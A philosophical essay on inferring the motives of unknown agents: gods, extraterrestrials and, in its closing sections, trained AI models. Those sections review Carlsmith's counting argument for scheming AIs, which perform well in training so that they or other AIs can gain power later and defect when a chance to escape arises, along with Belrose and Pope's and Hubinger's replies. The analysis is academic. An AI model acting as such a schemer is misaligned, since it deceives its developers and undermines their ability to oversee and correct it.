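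The argument from evil starts from a better position, because the God it targets already has stated goals and abilities. Theists traditionally describe God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. If a perfectly good being would want to prevent terrible suffering, and God could prevent it, then the suffering we see is improbable under theism. The critic still has to defend the claim that perfect goodness would lead such a being to want this.

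Theists often respond to the problem of suffering by saying that God may have reasons for permitting it that humans don't know about. A possible reason is enough to answer J. L. Mackie's 1955 argument that God and evil are logically incompatible. But to answer the claim that suffering would be improbable if God existed, the theist needs to say how probable such reasons are. Suppose the suffering we see has a probability of 0.01 if God has no hidden reason to permit it and 1 if God has one. If the theist gives a hidden reason a probability of 0.5, the probability of the suffering rises to 0.505. If the theist bases that 0.5 only on the premises that God exists and that suffering occurs, they have chosen the motive to fit the conclusion.

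The theist can avoid this by putting no number on hidden reasons and saying only that we don't know what God would want. That blocks the argument from evil, but also the argument from the eye. If we can't tell whether God would want to prevent a child's illness, it's hard to see how we can tell that God would want animals with good eyesight. Someone who wants to keep one argument and reject the other needs independent evidence about God's goals that covers eyesight but not illness. A believer might appeal to scripture, but would then have to defend trusting it as well.

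### Machines in a warehouse and signals from space

Sober's reply might seem too strong, because people often recognise a designed object without knowing what it is for. The biologist John Maynard Smith faced such a case in a warehouse where the people inspecting the machines did not know what they were for, though nobody doubted that they were machines.

The inspectors didn't need to know what each object was for, because they knew any makers would have been human. People build machines for many purposes, most of which involve cutting metal, drilling holes and fitting bolts. If we average over those purposes, weighted by what we know of human industry, human manufacture makes bolted metal parts far more probable than rust and weather do. The inspectors' independent evidence about the range of human goals and abilities was enough to settle whether someone had made the objects, but not what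 each one was for.

A radio signal from extraterrestrials is a harder case than the warehouse but an easier one than the eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we could in principle identify the traces of a non-human civilization without controversy, because the agents would be part of nature and the traces would be things that nature could not or would not produce unaided. The senders would be subject to the same physics as us, so we know something about what a transmitter can do. We know less about whether they would want to transmit, but a rough figure may be enough. If only one civilization in 10,000 would send a certain kind of signal, and natural sources had a one in a trillion chance of producing it, the signal would still favour a sender by 100 million to 1.

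The figure for natural sources can be badly wrong, though. In 1967 astronomers detected radio pulses so regular that they nicknamed the source LGM-1, for "little green men". It turned out to be a rotating neutron star, a kind of object nobody had yet seen pulse. Even a signal that certainly had a sender would be weak evidence of why it was sent. A friendly civilization and a predatory one might both use a narrow band of frequencies, because that is an efficient way to be heard over a long distance.

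### Can known agents supply the likelihood?

The philosopher Lydia McGrew argued in 2004 that Sober asks for too much. In her view, we can estimate how probable a certain kind of thing is under design from how often known agents make things of that kind, without first specifying the designer's goals.

Archaeologists can infer that a person probably made a flint with a symmetrical, sharpened edge, because many human groups made such flints and rivers and frost rarely produce them. They can compare these two rates without knowing whether the maker wanted to cut meat or scrape hides.

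The eye is a more difficult test for McGrew's method because the frequency depends on how the eye is described. Known agents have made millions of devices that focus light but have never made a living eye from scratch, so the frequency could be substantial or zero. To use the method, we need a reason to prefer one description, and we can't get one from the eye itself. The known agents are also nearly all human, and Lutz objects that the designer could be completely different from humans, for instance all-powerful and all-knowing.

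Lutz's objection isn't quite enough by itself, since the designer could also be rather like us. Someone might give a weight of 0.1 to the possibility of a human-like designer and use human frequencies for that part of the sum, but they would need independent support for the 0.1. McGrew's method then replaces the question of what the designer wants with the question of how much the designer resembles humans, which is no easier to answer without evidence about the resemblance.

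A defender of McGrew could say that the exact weight hardly matters if the rival hypothesis makes the eye improbable enough. That is a strong point against pure chance, and the same reasoning made the signal convincing. But the main rival to design is natural selection, which preserves small improvements and so makes a working eye vastly more probable than chance does. And even when a rough frequency is enough to identify a designer, it isn't much help in estimating motives. The frequency of sharpened flints is evidence of a toolmaker whether the tools were for butchery or for war.

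### Does the rule forbid ordinary inferences?

In *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022), Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan object instead that Sober's restriction on extra assumptions would commit him to rejecting clearly valid kinds of everyday reasoning.

Suppose a stamp collector comes home to a forced door and finds one album gone but the cash and jewellery untouched. She concludes that the burglar wanted stamps. Her only evidence about this burglar's motive is the theft itself, so Sober's third premise, read strictly, seems to rule out her inference.

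Suppose that 1% of burglars are after stamps and the rest are after valuables in general. The probability of taking only the album is 0.8 for a stamp thief and 0.001 for an ordinary burglar. Bayes' theorem gives 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.00099), so the probability that this burglar wanted stamps is 0.89. The collector has properly inferred a motive from behaviour. The 1% came from what people know about collectors and thieves, not from this burglar's behaviour.

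In a second version of the case, the door has not been forced. The album is missing, nothing else has changed, and she wonders whether there was a burglar at all. If there wasn't, the probability that she has mislaid the album is, say, 0.02. If there was, the probability of finding only the album gone is 0.008 + 0.00099, or about 0.009. The missing album therefore favours the innocent explanation by about 2 to 1. But she might reason that a burglar who took only the album was very probably after stamps, and so weight that motive at 0.89 instead of 0.01. The likelihood of the missing album under burglary then rises to 0.71, and the evidence appears to favour a burglar by about 36 to 1. This reasoning is circular, because she got the 0.89 by assuming that a burglar took the album.

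So Boudry and Leuridan would be right to reject a rule against ever inferring motives from behaviour. Sober needs to forbid only the collector's second inference, and a narrower rule does that while still allowing the first.

They also diagnose the design argument differently. They consider it testable, but think it conflicts with the evidence and fails to unify the facts, meaning that it doesn't explain many of them from a few common assumptions. This diagnosis suits a designer with stated goals. An estimator can guess from the eye that the designer aimed for efficiency, then test that guess on the panda's thumb. If it fits the thumb badly, a defender can give the designer a separate goal for the thumb and another for each further awkward organ, but each added goal makes the whole list less probable. Ten such goals, each with an independent probability of one half, have a joint probability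 of 1 in 1,024. Sober's diagnosis fits the unspecified designer better, because there is no stated goal to carry from one organ to the next. Lutz in effect accepts both diagnoses. He regards Intelligent Design as untestable, and creationism as disconfirmed unless its defenders shield it by changing other theories.

An estimator should base the weights on something other than the observation in question and use the same weights for every observation. The estimator may then revise the weights in light of what the agent apparently did, but can't use the revised weights to argue from the same deed that the agent was responsible, because that would count the deed twice. If there is no independent evidence about the weights, the estimator should give a range of likelihoods, which may be as wide as 0 to 1.

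New evidence could narrow that range. Lutz suggests that proponents of Intelligent Design look for communication from the designer, such as answers to questions or writing on untouched stone, though he notes that no uncontroversial example has appeared. Such writing would reveal the designer's intentions only if the designer were honest, because a trickster god might write one thing and do another. The estimator would therefore need evidence besides the writing that the designer is honest.

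## Drawing up the list of possible motives

An estimator with good independent evidence about an agent's goals can still apply it only to goals that somebody has thought of. Leaving a motive off the list in effect gives it a prior of zero, as with the overlooked predatory sender in the earlier example, and makes the listed candidates look better supported than they are.

In Part XI of David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo lists four possibilities for the first causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious in opposition to each other, or neither good nor malicious. He argues that the world's mixture of pleasure and misery counts against the first two. The steady, uniform laws of nature count against the third, since opposed good and evil powers would presumably disrupt each other's work. Philo concludes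 that the fourth is by far the most probable, and that the source of all things cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

This is a sensible comparison of likelihoods, but the list has gaps. Earlier in the same part, Philo's opponent Cleanthes suggests a benevolent author of limited power, who did as well as circumstances allowed. Philo replies that the world may be consistent with such an author but gives us no grounds to infer one. His four hypotheses then leave this author out, since they cover what the first cause wants but not what it can do. They also omit a single agent with mixed feelings about living things, which could rule through steady laws as easily as a kind one. "Neither" covers both a mindless cause and a designer with strong aims that were neither kind nor cruel, so it isn't really a motive, and giving it a high probability leaves most of the question open.

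### The mirror-image test

Hume put malice on the list next to goodness, which people seldom do when they hope for goodness. Law (2010) develops this pairing in *The evil-god challenge*, where he asks theists why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good god is a significantly more reasonable hypothesis than an equally powerful god who is perfectly evil. Most people dismiss the evil god because the world contains too much good, but the evil in the world seems to be an equally good reason to dismiss the good god.

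A critic can reverse theists' explanations for evil. If a good god permits cruelty because free will is valuable, an evil god might permit kindness so that people can be cruel by choice. If a good god allows hardship because it builds character, an evil god might allow happiness because losing it hurts. Law notes that people usually find the reversed explanations funny, and asks why they take the originals seriously.

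An estimator can use the same procedure on any unfamiliar mind, whether or not Law is right about God. The estimator writes down the opposite of each welcome motive, keeps the mind's abilities the same, and asks what favours one motive over the other. If a sender transmits plans for a machine that nobody on Earth understands, the plans fit both a wish to help us and a wish to harm us. Pessimists need the test too. Someone who suspects that a silent civilization is waiting to attack should also write down that it may be silent to avoid frightening us.

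Several philosophers think they can show that the two gods are not equally plausible. In *Meeting the evil god challenge*, Page and Baker-Hytch argue that Law's challenge fails unless the gods are equally coherent, equally well supported by evidence such as the existence of conscious life, and equally easy to reconcile with the mixture of good and evil.

Page and Baker-Hytch argue that an evil god is incoherent, partly because of what "bad" means. A bad knife or a bad husband falls short of the standard for things of that kind. If all badness is like this, evil depends on good, and no being could be both wholly evil and the ultimate source of everything. They also consider the view that nobody can want something without thinking it good, in which case a being that knew exactly what was bad would never want it. They don't claim to be certain of any of these theories, but if the theories that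 exclude an evil god have a combined probability of *n*, the probability of an evil god is at most 1 − *n*. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, responds by reversing the first argument, so that good becomes a mere absence of evil. Page and Baker-Hytch reply that he has reversed a weak version of it, and that the strong version rests on how people ordinarily use "good" and "bad", which can't be reversed in the same way.

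Some of these arguments exclude only the label "evil". Page and Baker-Hytch point out that if goodness is whatever God wills, nothing God wills could make him evil, however cruel it seems to us. But a creator who wants people to suffer would still be possible and would just count as good, so the argument doesn't help an estimator predict how such a being would treat people. The argument about desire is stronger because it would exclude the cruel motive itself.

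They argue from evidence by analogy with a dinner that either Derek or Laura cooked. The dish contains meat that took a lot of preparation, and Laura hates preparing meat, so Derek probably cooked it. Likewise, they argue, a good god would very probably create conscious beings, because goodness tends to spread and a loving being wants someone to love, whereas a wholly evil being might hate everything, including itself, and prefer to wallow alone. They fairly complain that nobody who presses the challenge has given a substantive account of the evil god's psychology.

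We know Laura, though, whereas the self-hating recluse is only one possible evil god. A sadist needs victims and would have as much reason to create them as a loving god has to create companions. Suppose the loving god and the sadist would each create conscious beings with probability 0.9, and the recluse with probability 0.1. The existence of conscious beings then favours the loving god over the recluse by 9 to 1, but doesn't favour the loving god over the sadist. If an evil god is equally likely to be a sadist or a recluse, it favours the loving god over an evil god by 1.8 to 1.

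"Evil" is therefore too vague to have a definite likelihood, and so are "good", "friendly" and "hostile". Page and Baker-Hytch show this with two more precise candidates, a god who wants maximal pain for every creature at all times and one who wants maximal pleasure. A pleasant afternoon refutes the first and a toothache refutes the second, but neither is much evidence against the vaguer gods that people argue about.

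Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, offers another reply that leaves the tie between the good and evil gods in place. He argues that the good in the world doesn't make belief in an evil god unreasonable, so Law cannot infer that belief in a good god is unreasonable. That may protect the theist from Law's conclusion, but an estimator who accepts it has one less reason to reject the evil god and no new reason to prefer the good one.

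### Building a list by dimensions

One way to get more precise candidate motives is to ask separate questions about the agent, combine the answers, and only then consider which combinations are plausible.

| Question | Some possible answers |
|---|---|
| What does it care about? | Its own survival, living things, knowledge, some quantity it wants more of, something humans have no word for |
| Over what time and distance? | Here and now, its own lifetime and region, everywhere and always |
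| How does it regard others? | As mattering in themselves, as partners, as tools, as threats, not at all |
| Is the concern final or instrumental? | Wanted for its own sake, wanted as a means |
| Does it have one coherent aim? | One aim, several that conflict, factions with different aims, habits that serve no aim |

These answers give 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 600 combinations. Many make little sense, and they shouldn't be assumed equally likely. The table is for finding motives that nobody would otherwise have proposed. For example, asking only whether an agent is friendly or hostile would miss one that cares about living things for their own sake, everywhere and always, but regards individuals only as tools. Such an agent might cull a species, including ours, to keep a biosphere healthy.

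People drop the last question most easily because the answer "no" makes prediction harder. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) assumes that an alien civilization would act as a unified agent towards outsiders, whatever its internal politics, because otherwise there would be too much room for speculation to frame a meaningful theory. That is a good reason to assume unity in a theory, but it isn't evidence that aliens are united. A divided civilization should stay on the list, even if nobody can predict much from it.

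### Does intelligence narrow the list?

If the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right, an estimator can't cross off a pointless or cruel aim on the ground that the agent is too intelligent to have it. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known example is an artificial agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As it learns more, it finds better ways of making paperclips, but nothing it learns, even about people, gives it a reason to stop. The idea goes back to Hume, who held that reason cannot move anyone to act without some desire.

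Critics who believe in objective moral truths can reply that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and be moved by them. This resembles the claim about desire that Page and Baker-Hytch use against the evil god. Bostrom answers that an agent could plan superbly and still lack whatever else it takes to be moved by moral truths. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that people who warn about artificial intelligence need two different notions of intelligence. To be a serious danger, the machine must be able to think about anything at least as well as we can, but to stay devoted to paperclips it must apparently never think critically about its own goal. A defender can say that the machine may well examine its goal and keep it, as parents can reflect on their love for their children without losing it. Nobody has observed a mind much more intelligent than a human, so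 for now the dispute depends on what intelligence involves and how reflection affects goals.

The thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns which combinations are possible, not how common they are. Bostrom allows exceptions even to that, since a very simple mind can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. But a motive only has to be possible to go on the list. An estimator who finds a clever paperclip-maker absurd can give it a very low prior, but shouldn't give it zero unless the critics' argument is certain.

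### Lists that look complete

An incomplete list usually looks much like a complete one. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice the difference, using fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their main tree sorted the reasons a car might not start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism), plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated each branch's share of failures. Some got a tree with three of the six named branches removed. If they had noticed the omission, they would have moved the missing share into "all other problems".

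| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine trouble | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities that people with the complete tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". In the first shortened tree, only about a sixth of the missing branches' probability went to "all other problems", and in the second, a little over a quarter. The rest went to the branches that people could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. Asking people to think about what was missing helped only partly, and experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. All of these people knew something about cars. People judging a list of alien motives have no comparable experience,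 so it would be surprising if they did better, though these experiments didn't test this.

The level of detail in a list affects people's estimates, as does what the list leaves out. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave the two parts a higher total than they had given the whole. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this effect in 1994 by asking students to estimate the probabilities of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. On average, the students gave natural causes a probability of 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The figure for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when they were split into accidents, homicide and the rest. Every death is either natural or unnatural, so the detailed estimates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 126%.

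Someone could therefore make aliens seem dangerous without stating any false probabilities, by listing conquest, enslavement, extermination and harvesting separately and putting everything pleasant under "peaceful". An optimist could do the reverse. The mirror-image test helps here too, because it requires the same level of detail on both sides of the list. Another precaution is to estimate the probability of a broad category first and then divide it among the category's parts. The broad estimate may still need revising, because splitting a category sometimes reminds people of real possibilities they had overlooked.

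### Room for motives nobody has thought of

The usual protection against an incomplete list is a catch-all, an entry for everything nobody has thought of. The fault-tree results suggest choosing its prior first, since people who leave it until last tend to give it whatever probability is left over from the named candidates. The best guide to that prior would be a record of how often similar lists had missed the true answer. If investigators' lists had missed it in three out of ten comparable cases, 0.3 would be a reasonable start, but hardly any such record exists for unfamiliar minds.

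Two people can also estimate how many motives they have missed by drawing up lists independently and comparing them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one person lists 10 motives, the other lists 12, and 8 are on both lists. The first person has found two thirds of the second person's motives. If the first person has also found two thirds of all the motives, there are about 15 altogether, and the two people have found 14 of them. Two humans will tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher. The estimate also doesn't give the probability that the right motive is missing, since even a single missing motive might be the right one.

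The likelihood is harder to set, because nobody knows what a sender with an unknown motive would write, but an estimator can try both extremes. In the earlier example, a message full of probing questions raised the probability of a resource-taking sender from 0.2 to 0.48. Reserving 0.2 for a catch-all reduces the three named priors in proportion, to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. If an unknown motive would never produce such a message, the posterior for taking resources is still 0.48. If an unknown motive would certainly produce it, that posterior is 0.28 and the catch-all gets 0.43. The estimate for taking resources is therefore a range from 0.28 to 0.48.

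The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding the problem by comparing only the named candidates. That works for some purposes, since taking resources stays 3.2 times as probable as exchanging knowledge in this example, however we treat the catch-all. But the comparison can't show that either motive is probable.

A catch-all is most useful when an observation is unlikely under every named motive. Suppose the message had a probability of 0.01 under each named motive, and the estimator guesses 0.1 under an unknown one. The catch-all's probability then rises from 0.2 to 0.71. This is a good reason to extend the list, though it doesn't identify the motive.

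### Why would aliens hide?

Lane's list of motives answers a common objection to the hypothesis that an extraterrestrial civilization is active on Earth today, which is that nobody would cross interstellar space only to hide from us. He thinks we can know nothing of such a civilization's ultimate goals, but he follows Bostrom and others in holding that almost any goal requires an agent to preserve itself and acquire resources. A very advanced civilization could make any physical product at home with fewer resources than it would need to fetch one, so it would want information from other planets. It would therefore try to remove threats and gather information, and it would do both in secret because, if we knew it was here, we might resist, bargain, or change in ways that made us less informative to study.

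Lane combines two older proposals. In the "dark forest" of Liu Cixin's science fiction, every civilization stays silent and destroys any others it finds before they can become dangerous. Lane objects that civilizations that cared only about survival could have sent probes to destroy us long ago, and we are still here. The interdict hypothesis is that aliens stay hidden to avoid spoiling the information Earth produces. Lane notes the objection that curiosity may be too weak a motive for a galaxy-wide effort. In his combined version, aliens watch us for as long as the value of the information outweighs the danger we pose.

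To some extent, this list was made to save a hypothesis. Lane adds the desire for information partly because a pure hunter would have killed us, so our survival can't count as further support for the combined motive. He has separate grounds for that desire, since information is useful for nearly any goal and even fairly simple animals seek novelty. A more serious problem is that his account fits almost any observation. Secrecy explains why we see nothing, and if people do see strange craft, Lane suggests mistakes, accidents or deliberate disclosure. Each suggestion is reasonable, but the probabilities of seeing nothing, seeing occasional oddities and seeing obvious aliens must add up to 1, and he doesn't say what probability he gives each.

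He also gives more weight to unknown alien behaviour than to unknown natural or human explanations. He warns against using assumptions about how aliens would behave to reject the hypothesis, because we surely haven't imagined every possibility. But he also wants to argue for aliens by ruling out natural and human explanations of particular sightings, and he accepts that this works only if an explanation nobody has thought of is unlikely. The regular pulses once nicknamed "little green men" had that kind of explanation. A fair calculation needs a catch-all for unknown phenomena as well as one for unknown alien motives.

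Lane says he wants only to show that the hypothesis is rational enough to consider. One plausible motive answers the objection that aliens could have no reason to hide. To show that hidden aliens are probable, he would also need to say how probable that motive is.

Vinding does attempt this in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, and stresses that his numbers are rough. He estimates a 10% chance that at least one civilization could have reached us by now and, if so, a 10% chance that it is here, which gives a 1% prior that aliens are here. The motive he finds most plausible is learning how life evolves on other planets, which could help a civilization predict what rivals it will eventually meet. If aliens were here, he estimates a 10% chance that we would see no trace of them, a 30% chance of occasional sightings, and a 60% chance that their presence would be obvious.

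This looks less like an attempt to rescue the hypothesis, because Vinding lets the evidence count against it. He gives most of the probability to a world we don't observe, so the absence of any trace reduces his 1% to about 0.1%. But he thinks it is closer to the truth that people occasionally see truly unusual craft. If we accept that description instead and use his 1.5% probability of such sightings without aliens, the posterior is about 17%. The choice between these two descriptions of the evidence matters far more than any refinement of the list. He also once planned a book arguing that we would never meet intelligent aliens, so he didn't start out wanting this conclusion.

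Vinding cites a Twitter poll in which Robin Hanson asked people for the most likely main motive for alien visits. More than 65% of the 1,243 respondents chose studying us as an independent example of evolution. Twitter polls allow only four answers, so this one has the same weakness as a shortened fault tree.

His estimate also uses the information motive twice, to judge whether aliens would come and whether they would stay hidden. A mistake about the motive would affect both answers, though he isn't counting the same evidence twice, because the questions are separate. If the chance of their being here and the chance of their leaving no trace were each a tenth of what he supposes, the posterior without any sightings would fall from about one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

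## Weighing motives by counting and by simplicity

Vinding's estimate of nearby aliens depends on percentages he chose by his own judgment. An estimator who distrusts such judgments might prefer a rule that sets the priors automatically. One well-known rule gives every possibility the same probability, and another gives simpler possibilities more. Wishful thinking could still influence the choices these rules require. The estimator has to decide where one possibility ends and the next begins in order to count them, and has to choose a language for describing them in order to measure their simplicity.

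### Equal shares for every possibility

According to the principle of indifference, possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to favour any of them. Huemer (2009) explains the principle's appeal in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. If a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a claim, then two claims are equally probable for a person who has no more reason to believe either claim than the other.

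Counting gives different probabilities depending on how we divide the possibilities. Dividing senders into kind and not kind gives kindness a probability of 1/2, while dividing them into kind, indifferent and hostile gives it 1/3. The earlier table of motives listed five ways of regarding others, which gives a probability of 1/5 that the sender regards others as mattering in themselves. The estimator knows the same amount about the sender in all three cases. An optimist can choose the first division and a pessimist the last, and both can say they followed a neutral rule.

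Some ways of dividing up the possibilities are plainly worse than others. Huemer imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs is 1/52, because there are 52 cards. Nobody is tempted to answer 1/6, which comes from dividing the possibilities into a three, a four or something else (1/3 each), and then dividing the fours into clubs and non-clubs (1/2 each).

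Other cases have two equally natural descriptions that give different probabilities. Huemer's example is a car journey of known distance, where we can spread the probability evenly over the possible speeds or over the possible times. The same problem arises for motives. Suppose a civilization would sacrifice one of its own members to save some minimum number of humans, and we know only that this number lies between one and two on average. Spreading the probability evenly over that range gives a 1/2 chance that the number is below 1.5. But we could equally say that the civilization values a human life at between half and all of one of its own. A number below 1.5 means a value above two thirds, which has a 2/3 chance if we spread the probability evenly over the possible values.

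The gap can be much wider. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* discusses a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over lengths and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes.

### Dividing at the level of causes

Huemer proposes applying the principle only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Causes, for example, are more basic than their effects, and parts are more basic than wholes. A car's speed explains how long the journey took, so probability should be spread evenly over speeds.

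Huemer's proposal affects how quickly an estimator should learn from behaviour. Suppose another civilization has cooperated in each of ten encounters. If we start by treating every sequence of cooperation and refusal as equally probable, the encounters are like tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of cooperation next time is still 1/2. If we start by treating every *proportion* of cooperation as equally probable, Laplace's rule of succession, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives 11/12 after ten encounters. A stable disposition to cooperate would explain the sequence, so on Huemer's proposal we should spread the initial probability evenly over the possible strengths of that disposition. This gives 11/12, and most people would agree that ten cooperative encounters should raise our estimate.

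Huemer's proposal is less helpful for choosing a prior over motives. Whether a civilization is kind, indifferent or hostile to us depends on its aims, which depend on its evolution and history. To follow the proposal, an estimator would have to spread probability over possible histories and know which aims each one leads to. The proposal is even harder to apply to the traditional God, because theists generally hold that nothing explains God's nature. The estimator then has no deeper level to assign probabilities to, and must again decide how to divide up the possible gods.

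### Four kinds of trained model

The most detailed dispute about counting motives concerns AI systems. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, often billions of them, in small steps that improve its score, called reward, on the training tasks. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. Models with quite different goals could earn the same high reward.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks which of these models training is likely to produce. He assumes the model pursues goals and understands that it is in training, and sorts the candidates into four classes. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to get good results.

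| Class | What it ultimately wants | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in the episode | Coins are its goal |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Something that goes closely with coins, such as reaching the end of the level where they always are | Pursuing its goal happens to bring in coins |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself | Coins earn reward |
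| Schemer | Almost anything that lies beyond the episode, such as gold for all time | Doing well now will help it or other AIs gain power later |

The first three classes are defined by their final motives, while a schemer is defined by an instrumental motive that a great many final motives could lead to. For example, a model might decide to collect coins for now whether it wanted to preserve forests or to prove theorems for the next thousand years.

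Carlsmith's strict counting argument is that non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas schemers can have any of a very wide range of goals. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore perform well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

He doesn't rely on it, because the conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each model that performs well. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants near Bob for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have gone to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste might reasonably give the two cuisines more equal probabilities than ten to one.

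Carlsmith does give weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so unless we have a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of schemer-like goals still matters to him, though he doesn't convert it into a probability. He wouldn't give similar weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since so few goals lead to that.

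Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal. He also worries that he may take scheming seriously mainly because the people around him do, in which case his prior would partly reflect what his colleagues talk about. He puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods, and describes this as a gut estimate.

Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, that might not matter much. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a car, yet factories build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can at least halve the range of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run might have more than a million.

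But the halving has to remove schemers faster than it removes other models. A step that rewards both equally doesn't change the odds between them, just as silence didn't for the frightened and the considerate civilizations. Carlsmith thinks schemers could plausibly earn less reward, because they have to do extra reasoning to work out why good performance serves their long-term goals and to watch for chances to defect.

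### Networks that ought to fail

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. A network generalises if it also gives good answers to problems it did not see in training, and overfits if it does well only on the training problems. To generalise, a network must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitted network can give almost any answers to new problems. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this argument we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

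Their example is a network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million functions that assign a sum to every pair. The training set had only 992 problems, and about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all of them right. The network learned to add even though the share of these functions that also get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute.

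Networks can fail in this way. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on problems outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training problems but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training starting nearby found a network that got 98.5% of new problems right. Some bad networks are therefore close to good ones, but training reliably avoids them.

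This is a strong objection to the strict argument. Anyone who infers from the number of possible schemers that a model is probably a schemer must explain why the same inference fails so badly for addition. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which they think is false in general. In their view, dice land on each side equally often only because people make them that way, so dice are no evidence that the principle works elsewhere.

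They think the hazy argument fails for the same reason, since many researchers used to feel that overfitting deserved substantial weight too. Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob, whose city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob played golf last week. Carlsmith doesn't think this should much change our estimate of where he ate, because someone can like both golf and Chinese food.

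A rough calculation shows that each side is partly right. Suppose we think Bob is equally likely to pick a venue at random or to pick a type of venue at random first. We should then put the probability of Chinese food at 62%. Bob is more likely to choose golf if he picks by type, so learning that he chose golf raises the probability that he picks by type from 50% to 79% and lowers the probability of Chinese food to 46%. Chinese food is still the best guess, but the golf is evidence against relying on the number of venues.

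The fact that trained networks generalise is much stronger evidence than one game of golf, and it practically rules out the idea that training picks functions at random. But if we respond by dividing the probability equally between types of model, each type's share depends on how we list them. Schemers would get 1/4 under Carlsmith's four classes, but 1/2 if we divided models into schemers and everything else.

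Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their attack on indifference can't justify so low a figure by itself, because discarding the number of possible schemers as evidence doesn't show that schemers are rare. They also need evidence that training works against schemers, and they briefly offer some. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. Carlsmith wants to hear more about which property training favours and schemers lack, since in one sense a schemer generalises perfectly well: it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

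He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems reasonable to give each of them a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even though the murderer wasn't picked at random. Counting seems acceptable here because people are a natural unit and we know of nothing that makes one more likely than another. We have no such natural unit for goals, and we have good reason to think that training favours some goals over others.

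### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, presented a version of the counting argument in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs or parameter settings rather than functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different settings can compute the same function.

In the addition example, each answer is one of 19,999 numbers and takes about 14 bits to store, so a program that simply lists the 992 training answers needs about 14,000 bits. Suppose a program that really adds needs 1,000 bits, and the rest of the memory can contain anything. Each spare bit doubles the number of versions of a program. The adding program has about 13,000 more spare bits, so programs that add outnumber programs that memorise by about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to 1. This is true even if the memorising program uses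 its spare bits to produce arbitrary answers to new problems.

Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that the network will generalise, and the parody does not refute it. But that doesn't show that the count favours schemers. That depends on how many parameter settings correspond to each goal in a real network, and Hubinger agrees that nobody understands networks well enough to count those settings.

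In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader suggested that schemers might still be favored because a program that pursues whatever is stored in a certain place in its memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness as its goal. The shorter program would nearly always end up with a goal that nobody intended, and if it were capable enough, it would give the right answers in training to further that goal. This argument assumes that the model has a separate place for its goal and can already scheme.

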